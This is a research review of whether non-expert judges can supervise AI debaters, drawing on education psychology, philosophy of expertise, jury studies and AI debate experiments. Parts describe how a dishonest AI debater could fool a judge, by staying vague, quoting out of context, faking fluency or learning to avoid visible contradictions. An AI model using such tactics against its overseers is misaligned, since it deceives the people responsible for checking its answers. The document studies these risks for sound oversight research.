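Unlike someone listening to a lecture, a judge can reread the text and take notes. This makes the limit less strict, but looking back and forth between related passages also uses working memory. With enough time, a patient novice will form the missing schemas and no longer be a novice. How long that takes depends on the subject. An afternoon might be enough to understand lead-time bias, but not to learn to read a suspicious shadow on a scan.

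### What novices notice

Schemas affect which problems look alike to a person. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates to sort textbook mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

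Debaters often argue by comparison, so the same habit could mislead a judge. Suppose the debater defending the screening programme cites a second cancer, for which screening did reduce deaths. The comparison looks natural to a novice because both programmes screen for cancer. The epidemiologist would first ask whether the second programme mainly found tumours that would have killed. She might prefer to compare the first programme to a school that raises its pass rate by entering extra pupils who were always going to pass. That comparison captures overdiagnosis well, but a novice could easily dismiss it as unrelated to medicine. Chi and her co-authors studied how people sort problems, so their experiment does not show how often novices accept a bad comparison from a debater.

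### The expertise reversal effect

Explaining more helps novices, who may lack schemas for the subject, but the same explanation can hinder people who already know the subject. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

Kalyuga describes an experiment that he, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998, in which trainees learned to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first, the trainees learned best from diagrams with embedded explanatory text. After intensive training, the advantage of the text shrank, and after still more training, they did better on tests when they had studied the diagram alone. They also rated the diagram alone as easier to learn from.

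His review gives many such comparisons as effect sizes. An effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. It is not the same as d′, the measure of discrimination. In these four examples, a positive d means learners did better with more support.

| More support | Less support | Novices | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with embedded text (fault-finding test) | Diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
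| Worked examples of how to use a database | Exploring the program | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Text with a labelled computer simulation | Text alone | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Reading passage with definitions above the hard words | Glossary at the end | 0.30 | −0.53 |

In a full reversal, novices do significantly better with more support and knowledgeable learners do significantly better with less. In a partial reversal, only one group shows a reliable difference, but the two groups still respond differently enough for the interaction to be significant. The database experiment produced a partial reversal, in which novices learned more from the worked examples and the others showed no reliable difference between the two methods. Researchers find partial reversals more often than full ones.

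According to Kalyuga, the effect occurs because knowledgeable learners find it hard to ignore a redundant explanation. They compare it with what they already know, which takes up working memory they could have used for something new. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler found a similar pattern in 2010 with extracts from Shakespeare. Tenth-grade students understood more when a modern English version accompanied each line, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

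"Expertise" has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it to mean fluency in one class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. By this standard, a cardiology professor judging an argument about kidney transplants may need a beginner's support for some of it and find the rest redundant.

*A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, covers 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), and learners with a lot of it did worse (d = −0.428). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average low-knowledge learner who received more support outscored about 69% of the low-knowledge learners who received less. For high-knowledge learners, the figure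 is about 33%.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. Learning and the Brain also points out that no exact line separates low prior knowledge from high, so a developer can't use the meta-analysis to look up how much background to give a particular judge. If the result carries over to judges at all, adding background to a transcript would help some judges in a mixed pool and hinder others.

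### Texts that leave gaps

An argument can also be easier or harder to follow depending on how much of the reasoning the writer spells out. One text might say that a heart valve leaks and that the heart grows larger. A more coherent text would add that the heart grows because it has to pump the leaked blood again.

In *Are good texts always better?* (1996), McNamara and colleagues compared a coherent version of a science text with a version that had gaps. Kalyuga reports that on questions requiring inference or problem solving, readers who knew little about the subject did better after the coherent version, while those who knew more did better after the version with gaps. On questions about what the text had said, both groups did better with the coherent version. A developer who checked judges' understanding by asking them to restate an argument would therefore have missed that knowledgeable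 readers reasoned less well after the coherent version.

Researchers disagree about the cause. McNamara and her co-authors think that gaps make knowledgeable readers work harder on the text, so they understand it better. Kalyuga thinks the result could be another case of redundant explanation using up working memory, and notes that experts in similar experiments reported less mental load with shorter formats. If the benefit comes from effort, a protocol could keep the full explanation and ask a judge who knows the subject to do something with it, such as predict the next step, but if it comes from reduced load, the extra task would make things worse.

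Memory for detail is also an unreliable sign of expertise. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas, 2012) discusses studies in which medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than experienced doctors. A quiz on the details of a transcript could therefore rank a novice judge above a specialist.

### Subjects without a set method

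Much of the early research on the reversal effect used circuits, algebra or computer programs, where a task has a correct answer and a standard way to reach it. Developers most want human judges for questions that usually have neither, such as whether a policy report is sound. Evidence from less structured tasks is thinner and less consistent.

*Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* describes an experiment on choosing a treatment for a patient. Worked examples improved the performance of novice and advanced learners on new problems by similar amounts, so there was no reversal. The advanced learners had some clinical experience but had not fully mastered the task, and the paper suggests this is why they could still learn from examples.

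*The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* calls the findings on prior knowledge contradictory and cites an experiment in which worked examples of mathematical argumentation helped the students who knew more, possibly because they could separate relevant from irrelevant information and fit the new material into existing schemas. Judging a debate also requires separating relevant from irrelevant information. If judges respond as those students did, extra explanation would widen the gap between experts and novices.

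The result may also depend on what the test measures. In *Who regulates?*, a study of computer-based learning, prior knowledge changed the effect of support on comprehension, but did not significantly change the effect of support on recall or on the ability to apply the material elsewhere.

Judges might also be allowed to choose the format of the explanations they see. In *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations*, Revenga-Lozano, Avila and colleagues (2026) followed 661 German school pupils who practised physics problems online and could open verbal, graphical or mathematical explanations after each answer. Among pupils who were weak in mathematics or in all three formats, those who varied the format tended to score higher on the final test than those who relied mainly on verbal explanations. The strongest pupils showed no such advantage. Because the pupils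 chose their own formats, differences in motivation may explain this result. There was also little sign that they chose according to their needs, since their initial skill in each format did not predict which formats they opened. Judges given the same choice may be no better at picking the explanations that would help them.

### How much knowledge is enough

*Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 8,776 effect sizes from 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. This is the largest body of evidence on prior knowledge, but it contains no figure for how much a judge has to know before an explanation becomes usable, which developers would like to have.

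People who knew more before a period of learning usually knew more after it. The average correlation was r = 0.534, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A high correlation doesn't show that knowledge helps people learn, because it can arise without any learning. If three students score 20, 50 and 80 on a test, sit through a useless lesson and then score 20, 50 and 80 again, the correlation is 1.

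To measure learning itself, Simonsmeier and colleagues also looked at normalised gains:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

This is the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieves. Someone who goes from 0 to 50 out of 100 has a gain of 0.5, and so does someone who goes from 80 to 90. The formula lets learners who start near the top show progress, but it can also hide that one person gained five times as many points as another.

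The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gains was −0.059, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but individual results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.688 to 0.621. The people who knew most at the start gained much more than everyone else in some studies and much less in others. Only 6% of the correlations were stronger than 0.50 in either direction, though, and 37% were between −0.10 and 0.10.

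People with more prior knowledge gained more when the teaching included written material (r = 0.219). Without written material, the correlation was −0.194, although this was not reliably different from zero. Simonsmeier and her co-authors know of no theory that predicts this pattern. Prior knowledge also gave a greater advantage when the instruction was more demanding. Judges in most debate experiments read written arguments, which can be very demanding, so a judge's lack of knowledge may be a greater disadvantage than the overall average suggests. Both findings come from exploratory comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways.

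### How knowledge helps and how it hinders

Simonsmeier and colleagues describe five ways prior knowledge can help learning and five ways it can hinder learning. The examples here apply these ten ways to judges.

| How it helps | Example |
|---|---|
| It guides attention. | An accountant turns first to the cash-flow statement. |
| It makes new information easier to interpret and store. | A nurse knows what a falling oxygen level means for the patient. |
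| It lets people group details into chunks. | An epidemiologist reads three sentences as lead-time bias. |
| It includes strategies that have worked before. | A programmer tests a function with an empty list. |
| It helps people assess how credible a source is and how plausible a claim is. | A chemist doubts a reaction that yields more material than went in. |

| How it hinders | Example |
|---|---|
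| False or incomplete knowledge leads to wrong conclusions. | Someone who has only seen flat ground infers a flat Earth. |
| Attention goes to features that mattered in the past. | A doctor sees a familiar disease and misses a rarer one. |
| Long practice makes a procedure automatic and inflexible. | An auditor runs the usual checks on an unusual fraud. |
| Related memories interfere with one another. | A lawyer confuses the facts of two similar cases. |
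| Correct knowledge from one area misleads in another. | A child who knows whole numbers thinks 1/8 is larger than 1/4. |

Several of the hindrances affect even people with plenty of correct knowledge, so an expert is not necessarily a reliable judge. Kalyuga adds that false knowledge persists partly because a familiar folk belief takes little effort to use, while reasoning through an alternative takes a lot. People may therefore rely on the belief even after learning the scientific account, and a judge who did so wouldn't feel that anything was missing.

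The average correlation with gains could be near zero because these influences often cancel out. Simonsmeier and colleagues suggest another possibility, that learners need only a certain minimum of prior knowledge. A child has to understand whole numbers before learning fractions, but beyond that, being slightly quicker at mental arithmetic may make no difference. If most participants were already above the minimum for their lesson, differences in their prior knowledge would not predict their gains. The data can't show which explanation is right.

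Whether judges need a minimum level of prior knowledge would affect how developers choose them. If there is a minimum, developers could find it for each subject, set an entrance test and treat everyone who passes as equally ready. If prior knowledge instead helps with some material and harms with other material, a judge could pass the test and still be misled by something they know. Even if each subject has a minimum, developers couldn't infer the one for immunology from the one for fractions, so a general threshold is unlikely.

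Some evidence suggests that short preparation makes a difference. In nine randomised trials, researchers spent between 5 minutes and 3 hours preparing participants for the main lesson, teaching some more than others. The correlation between this prior knowledge and what people knew after the lesson was 0.394. However, none of these trials supplied a figure for knowledge gains, so the better-prepared participants may have kept their head start without learning any more from the lesson.

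Only 3% of the effect sizes came from studies that measured false beliefs before or after learning. In these studies, people who started with more false beliefs ended with less correct knowledge (r = −0.472) and more false beliefs (r = 0.571). None of the studies reported how false beliefs related to knowledge gains.

### Learning a lesson and judging a dispute

The whole case rests on studies of how much people learned from teaching that was meant to be correct. The trainees' wiring diagrams and the notes on Shakespeare were there to help, and a test after such a lesson rewards students for absorbing what it taught. More studies of this kind would therefore not show whether a judge can recognize a deceptive explanation.

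If the text in the wiring diagram misstated what one of the switches does, the trainees who learned most from it would probably be worst at finding faults. The effect size of 0.505 for more support therefore cannot be converted into a gain in d′. Support might free enough working memory for a novice to notice a contradiction, or it might make a false explanation as easy to absorb as a true one. Experiments on the easiness effect give some reason to worry about the second outcome, because they found that laypeople believe explanations more when they are easy to understand.

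A judge may also need less knowledge than the learning studies suggest. A student has to remember the material and use it later without help, whereas a judge only has to reach a verdict, and in a debate an opponent can point out the flaw. In the screening example, the honest debater could describe the patient who dies at 73 whether she is diagnosed at 66 or at 70. That case might be enough for a judge who doesn't understand overdiagnosis to reject the other side's reply. But the dishonest debater could also choose a vivid case, such as a patient who was treated early and is still alive at 90, and the judge would then have to know why the first case is more informative about the survival rate than the second.

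Assessing a claim's plausibility is the use of prior knowledge closest to a judge's work. Simonsmeier and colleagues did not measure it, because they included only studies whose outcome was knowledge or achievement. To test it directly, researchers could show correct and wrong explanations, some with extra support and some without, to people with different levels of prior knowledge. They would then calculate how well each group distinguished correct explanations from wrong ones with and without the support.

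## The view that a judge should assess the speakers rather than the argument

Most people rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they couldn't follow, judging them by reputation or by whether the last repair worked. A judge who cannot learn enough to follow an argument might similarly assess which speaker is more likely to be right. Philosophers disagree about how well this works, and psychologists have observed mock jurors trying it.

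### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its standard form in *Experts*. A novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust the ones they have, and cannot become an expert before the decision is due. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman asked whether a novice can have good reasons for preferring one expert to the other.

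He compares them to jurors who hear two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. A juror who wasn't there can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

Experts' arguments contain some statements that a novice can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, and many that a novice can't, which he calls esoteric. In the dispute about cancer screening, "the region's death rate has not changed" is exoteric for a judge who can look up official figures. "A third of the tumours that screening finds would never cause harm" is esoteric, even though the judge knows every word.

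A novice has *direct* justification for a conclusion when they have good reason to believe the premises and to think that the premises support it. Halving an argument aims at direct justification by trying to end on a claim the judge can check. *Indirect* justification starts from how the experts perform. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and he fails to answer any of hers. The novice can't tell whether any of her answers is correct, but may infer that she probably knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman considers this reasonable but inconclusive evidence. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater or a coached witness can produce them without knowing much.

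### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five sources, starting with the experts' arguments. The other four are the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

To show that interests matter, he cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias is harder for a novice to notice when the expert's whole field shares it.

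Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Patients can likewise see whether a treatment worked, and a doctor who repeatedly picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing. An expert whom novices have verified in this way can then vouch for others. Jurors, however, can't collect the track records of the witnesses in front of them.

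### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman uses probability theory to show why a novice shouldn't simply side with the larger group. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts, X and Y, believe it. A novice who learns both facts should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first ratio is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is the value that Y's opinion adds. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

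Suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at 50% should move to 80% on learning that X believes H. If Y has the same success rate and separately concludes that H is true, the novice should move to about 94%. If Y copies X, the novice should stay at 80%, even though Y is as reliable as X. Y's agreement helps only if Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes, perhaps by running a separate experiment or testing X's reasons.

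Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third parties.

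### Can novices read the signs?

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that ordinary citizens can reliably assess whether trustworthy scientists agree, and uses global warming as her example.

Grundmann, in *Experts*, also relies on agreement among scientists, but rejects Goldman's use of performance in debate because a quack may raise and answer objections as well as a real expert, or better. A stricter test would count only *good* objections and *correct* answers, but a novice would need expertise to apply it. He also thinks track records have limited use, since historians and mathematicians, for example, rarely make predictions a layperson can check. He advises novices to start by checking whether a speaker belongs to the scientific community, follow its consensus, and withdraw trust if there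 are signs that the science has stopped working properly, as happened with Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, extends Grundmann's objection to the whole list. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and to assess that charge a novice would have to know how far climate scientists ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise in the field. The sceptics can also point to scientists' dependence on grants, and to supporters with excellent credentials, such as a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts who aren't skilled at debating. *Who Speaks for Science?* similarly argues that non-experts can't protect themselves from someone posing as a spokesperson for science by noticing misstatements, as a specialist can.

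Levy accepts that people use Goldman's signs and often end up trusting the right experts. But he thinks people can only use the signs to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones, so the signs don't help someone who started with the wrong sources or has no idea whom to trust. He also notes that disputes tend not to last when the experts' track records are easy to check. These limits are a serious problem for Goldman's list when somebody is working to imitate the signs, but they matter much less to a driver choosing between two honest mechanics.

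### Competent outsiders

The psychologist Rainer Bromme and his colleagues treat reliance on experts as a skill. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe capable laypeople as "competent outsiders", who find the right experts and leave the evaluation to them. *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* describes this as asking "whom to believe" instead of "what is true", while watching for deception. According to *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, people who ask this question online look for expertise, integrity and benevolence in a source.

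For example, someone might want to know whether mRNA vaccines can alter a person's genes in the long term. *Informed trust in science* points out that scientists agree this can't happen, but that a layperson can easily find reasons for doubt, such as how new the vaccines are. It argues that citizens ultimately have to treat such a question as one of trust.

Bromme and Eva Thomm found that university students who claimed little scientific knowledge could still tell which kind of expert to ask. WAMC's *We May Not Need an Electorate of Scientists* (2016) cautions that university students probably know more science than the average voter. It adds that both sides in most public controversies have relevant experts, so knowing which kind to ask doesn't settle who is right. A debate judge has the same difficulty. The strategy also requires people to realise that they are outsiders, and Scharrer and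 her co-authors warn that easily understood text makes them forget this.

### What jurors do with credentials

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the evidence. They showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a mock trial. The plaintiff said that exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company he was suing.

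The researchers varied only the biochemist's language and credentials. He gave the same evidence either in plain language or in technical language, with terms such as "hepatomegaly". His credentials were either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and many fewer articles. The company's expert always spoke technically and had impressive credentials. Each juror gave a verdict without discussing the case.

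| Biochemist's testimony | Credentials | Jurors who sided with the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was technical, strong credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate that PCBs were to blame. When the testimony was in plain language, the biochemist with modest credentials was somewhat more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

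Each group had only 12 to 16 people. Cooper and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but this looks like a mistake. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives a two-sided p of about 0.18 for those counts. The probability estimates are better evidence, since the effect of credentials on them clearly depended on the wording (p < 0.001).

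The jurors correctly answered an average of 7.3 out of 10 true-or-false questions about the trial, compared with the 5 expected from guessing. Memory scores did not differ between the conditions, so a quiz on the testimony would not have revealed which jurors were relying on credentials. The invented case had no correct verdict, so the experiment can't show whether credentials made the jurors less accurate. Relying on credentials could be sensible if experts with better credentials are right more often.

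### When a second expert replies

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court argued that if unsound science reaches a jury, cross-examination and contrary evidence will limit the damage. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research on this assumption in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some jurors read no reply to the expert, while others read either a standard reply from a prosecution expert or one that addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either reply became sceptical of both experts and convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad. A reply that taught them to recognise bad research would have made them discount flawed research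 more than sound research. Levett (2005) saw the same general scepticism in three further studies, reported in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*.

The jurors raised their threshold for believing an expert, but their d′ did not improve, meaning they got no better at separating good testimony from bad. The experiment roughly resembles a comparison of consultancy with debate, because it adds an opponent to a single speaker. Its result is discouraging for debate, because the judge has to favour one side and can only guess if they distrust both equally.

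Kovera reports two exceptions. An opposing expert helped jurors when a visual demonstration showed them the flaws in a study and how those flaws undermined its conclusions. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped them notice that a study had no control group, but it didn't help with unreliable tests or with studies that didn't measure what they were supposed to. Both successes came from explaining a specific flaw, so they support direct justification more than they support judging the speakers.

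Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The quality of the research didn't affect whether judges would admit an expert's testimony. Kovera and her colleagues also asked lawyers about the same material, and 95% said they would try to exclude it, regardless of its quality.

### Two copies of one AI model

Goldman's two experts are different people with different histories. Developers can run a debate between two copies of one AI model, and most of the items on his list then can't help a judge decide which copy to trust.

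Credentials can't help the judge choose between the two copies, because both have the same developer and the same test scores. A debater could still claim to have consulted leading cardiologists. The jury experiment suggests that such a claim would be most persuasive when the argument is hardest to follow. This is a good reason for a protocol to forbid claims of authority that nobody can check.

The judge also loses the evidence of independent agreement when a coin toss assigns the answers. A copy is then equally likely to defend H whether H is true or false, so the judge learns nothing from the side it takes. Assigning ten more copies to defend the same answer doesn't change this. Copies that answer freely can add some evidence if they agree more often when the first answer is right than when it is wrong, but they will all repeat an error that they learned in training. A model from another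 company is more independent, although the two models may have learned from many of the same texts.

**Interests** don't favour either side. Each copy gains by winning, so the judge has equal reason to distrust both.

**Track record** is still useful, but only for assessing the model as a whole. Unlike a juror, developers can test the model on hundreds of questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, such as whether a program runs. A good record is a reason to take the model's own answer seriously. But in a debate with assigned answers, the judge can't use it to work out which copy is defending the answer the model would have given.

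Arguments are the only source left that can separate the two sides, and Goldman's reason for using them no longer applies. He infers greater expertise from better performance, but neither copy knows more than the other. Performance can still be evidence about the answers. When one human expert outperforms another, she may just be the better debater. Two copies are equally skilled, so if one keeps getting into difficulty, a likely explanation is that its answer is harder to defend. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and his co-authors assume, that answer is probably false. The inference depends on this assumption. It can fail when a debater hides a flaw in an obfuscated argument, and it can mislead a judge who already believes the false answer.

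Some signs of difficulty are easier to fake than others.

| Sign | What a non-expert judge can check | What a trained debater could do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Whether two of a debater's statements conflict | Stay vague and commit to very little |
| Unanswered objections | Whether the debater replied | Give a reply that only sounds relevant |
| Quotations | Whether the words are in the source | Quote accurately but leave out the context |
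| Fluency and confidence | Nothing about the subject | Imitate them completely |

Contradictions are useful evidence because the judge doesn't need to know which statement is false. But a skill gap can keep the judge from noticing them. Someone who doesn't know the terms won't see a conflict between "the tumour is benign" and "the tumour has metastasised". A novice may also think that "more patients survive for five years" contradicts "the death rate has not fallen", although both are true in the screening example.

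Unanswered objections are weaker evidence than they appear. Under Goldman's test, a judge checks only whether an expert offers something that looks like a rebuttal, and a capable language model can nearly always do that. Under a word limit, a debater can also raise more objections than its opponent has room to answer, so the honest side may be the one that leaves some unanswered. A judge might even treat the existence of an objection as testimony against an answer, though both answers in a debate attract objections.

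A quotation is harder to fake if software checks it against the source, as in the debates that Michael et al. ran. This check requires no expertise, but the judge still has to decide what the quotation implies.

Developers could measure how reliable each sign is. For example, in debates on questions with known answers, they could count how often the debater that contradicted itself was defending the wrong answer. They would have to repeat the count during training, because a model that loses whenever it contradicts itself will learn to avoid visible contradictions, whether or not its answers improve.

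A competent outsider who can't tell which expert to believe would ask someone else. Debate judges who report probabilities can show that they are unsure by staying near 50%, and developers could send those questions to a specialist. If judges only name a winner, their guesses look the same as their considered verdicts in the training data.

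## Whether experiments with hidden texts apply to judges who lack expertise

Most of the evidence that debate helps a judge comes from experiments in which the debaters have read a text and the judge has not. These judges lack information that the debaters have. A person supervising a more capable AI system will often lack the system's skill as well, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply in that case.

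Michael and colleagues hid the text so that the judge would have to depend on the debaters, as people would when judging systems that know much more than they do. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call this an artificial limit. They want experiments in which the judge is less able than the debaters, not just less informed, because advanced AI systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning, mathematics and creativity.

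### Short debates about stories

The first experiments in this line found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 people online to answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions that later experiments reused. Most of the questions concern science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each judge chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Writers who knew the story had prepared an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer and picked one to three short passages to support it.

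The judge had 90 seconds and could look through the whole story. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the selected passages. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy to 71.7%. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some because they found them misleading.

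The two arguments in these debates did not respond to each other, so the same group added a reply to each one in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per verdict and let them abstain. With the arguments and replies, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the selected passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still didn't help. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

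### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but showed the judge only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

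Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge did not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence. None of these judges began with a strong opinion about the story, unlike the judges with false beliefs whom Carro and colleagues tested in 2026.

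When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI debaters' arguments by having each debater write 16 versions of its argument every turn and another model select the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotations came from the story. The human results come from 21 judges, whom the researchers chose from 30 partly for the quality of their explanations.

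| What the judge had | AI judge (GPT-4 Turbo) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

A coin toss would score 50%, so the AI judge knew nothing useful without help. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the judge's disadvantage a protocol removes with the formula

share of gap closed = (accuracy with protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy alone)

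Debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap for the AI judge, calculated as (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48). The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not those in the two 2022 experiments. Their debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't skim the story. Khan and colleagues later found evidence against the first two reasons, at least when the debaters are AI models. Extra rounds didn't make judges more accurate, and human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. That leaves the hidden story as the most likely reason, although the debaters and judges also differed between the studies.

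### Judges who can see the whole question

Before they settled on stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate without hiding any text. GPT-4 debated questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and university subjects, and a weaker model, Claude 2, judged. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it was too weak to evaluate the arguments. They also tried GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, but the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue well.

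Kenton and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks, hid nothing in five, and used images in the ninth. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strength judged. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
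|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most informative. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to use any debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no gap to close when nothing was hidden. For the two judges in between, debate's clear advantage became small or disappeared when nothing was hidden. Even the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence, because one of four comparisons can easily reach p = 0.037 by chance.

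Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Twelve came from a logic task made up of invented rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error. Often the judge ruled the wrong way even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Debate relies on the opponent to point out flaws, so these failures are more worrying than cases in which nobody noticed the flaw. However, they don't directly show the effect of a skill gap, since the judge was as capable as the debaters.

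### Non-programmers judging programs

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which a group at New York University tried to create a large skill gap by having people who had never programmed judge debates about computer code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output the function would produce. Nothing about the program was hidden. The researchers reasoned that if people with no training could judge such debates well, experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does.

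The five judges had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they knew how debate and consultancy worked. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies and could use a search engine throughout.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Short exercises (HumanEval) | Harder interview-style problems (APPS) |
| AI model arguing | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
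| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the right answer in debates | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the right answer in consultancies | 82% | 70% |

Judges were right more often with consultancy than with debate, the reverse of the result with stories. Over both pilots, they were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates. But these samples are tiny. Sixteen out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and the same five people gave all the verdicts.

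The second pilot was also an easy test of consultancy. Judges gave the right answer an average probability of 65.6% when the consultant defended it and 87.5% when the consultant attacked it. The overall average was 70%, so eight of the ten consultants must have been defending the right answer. A judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%.

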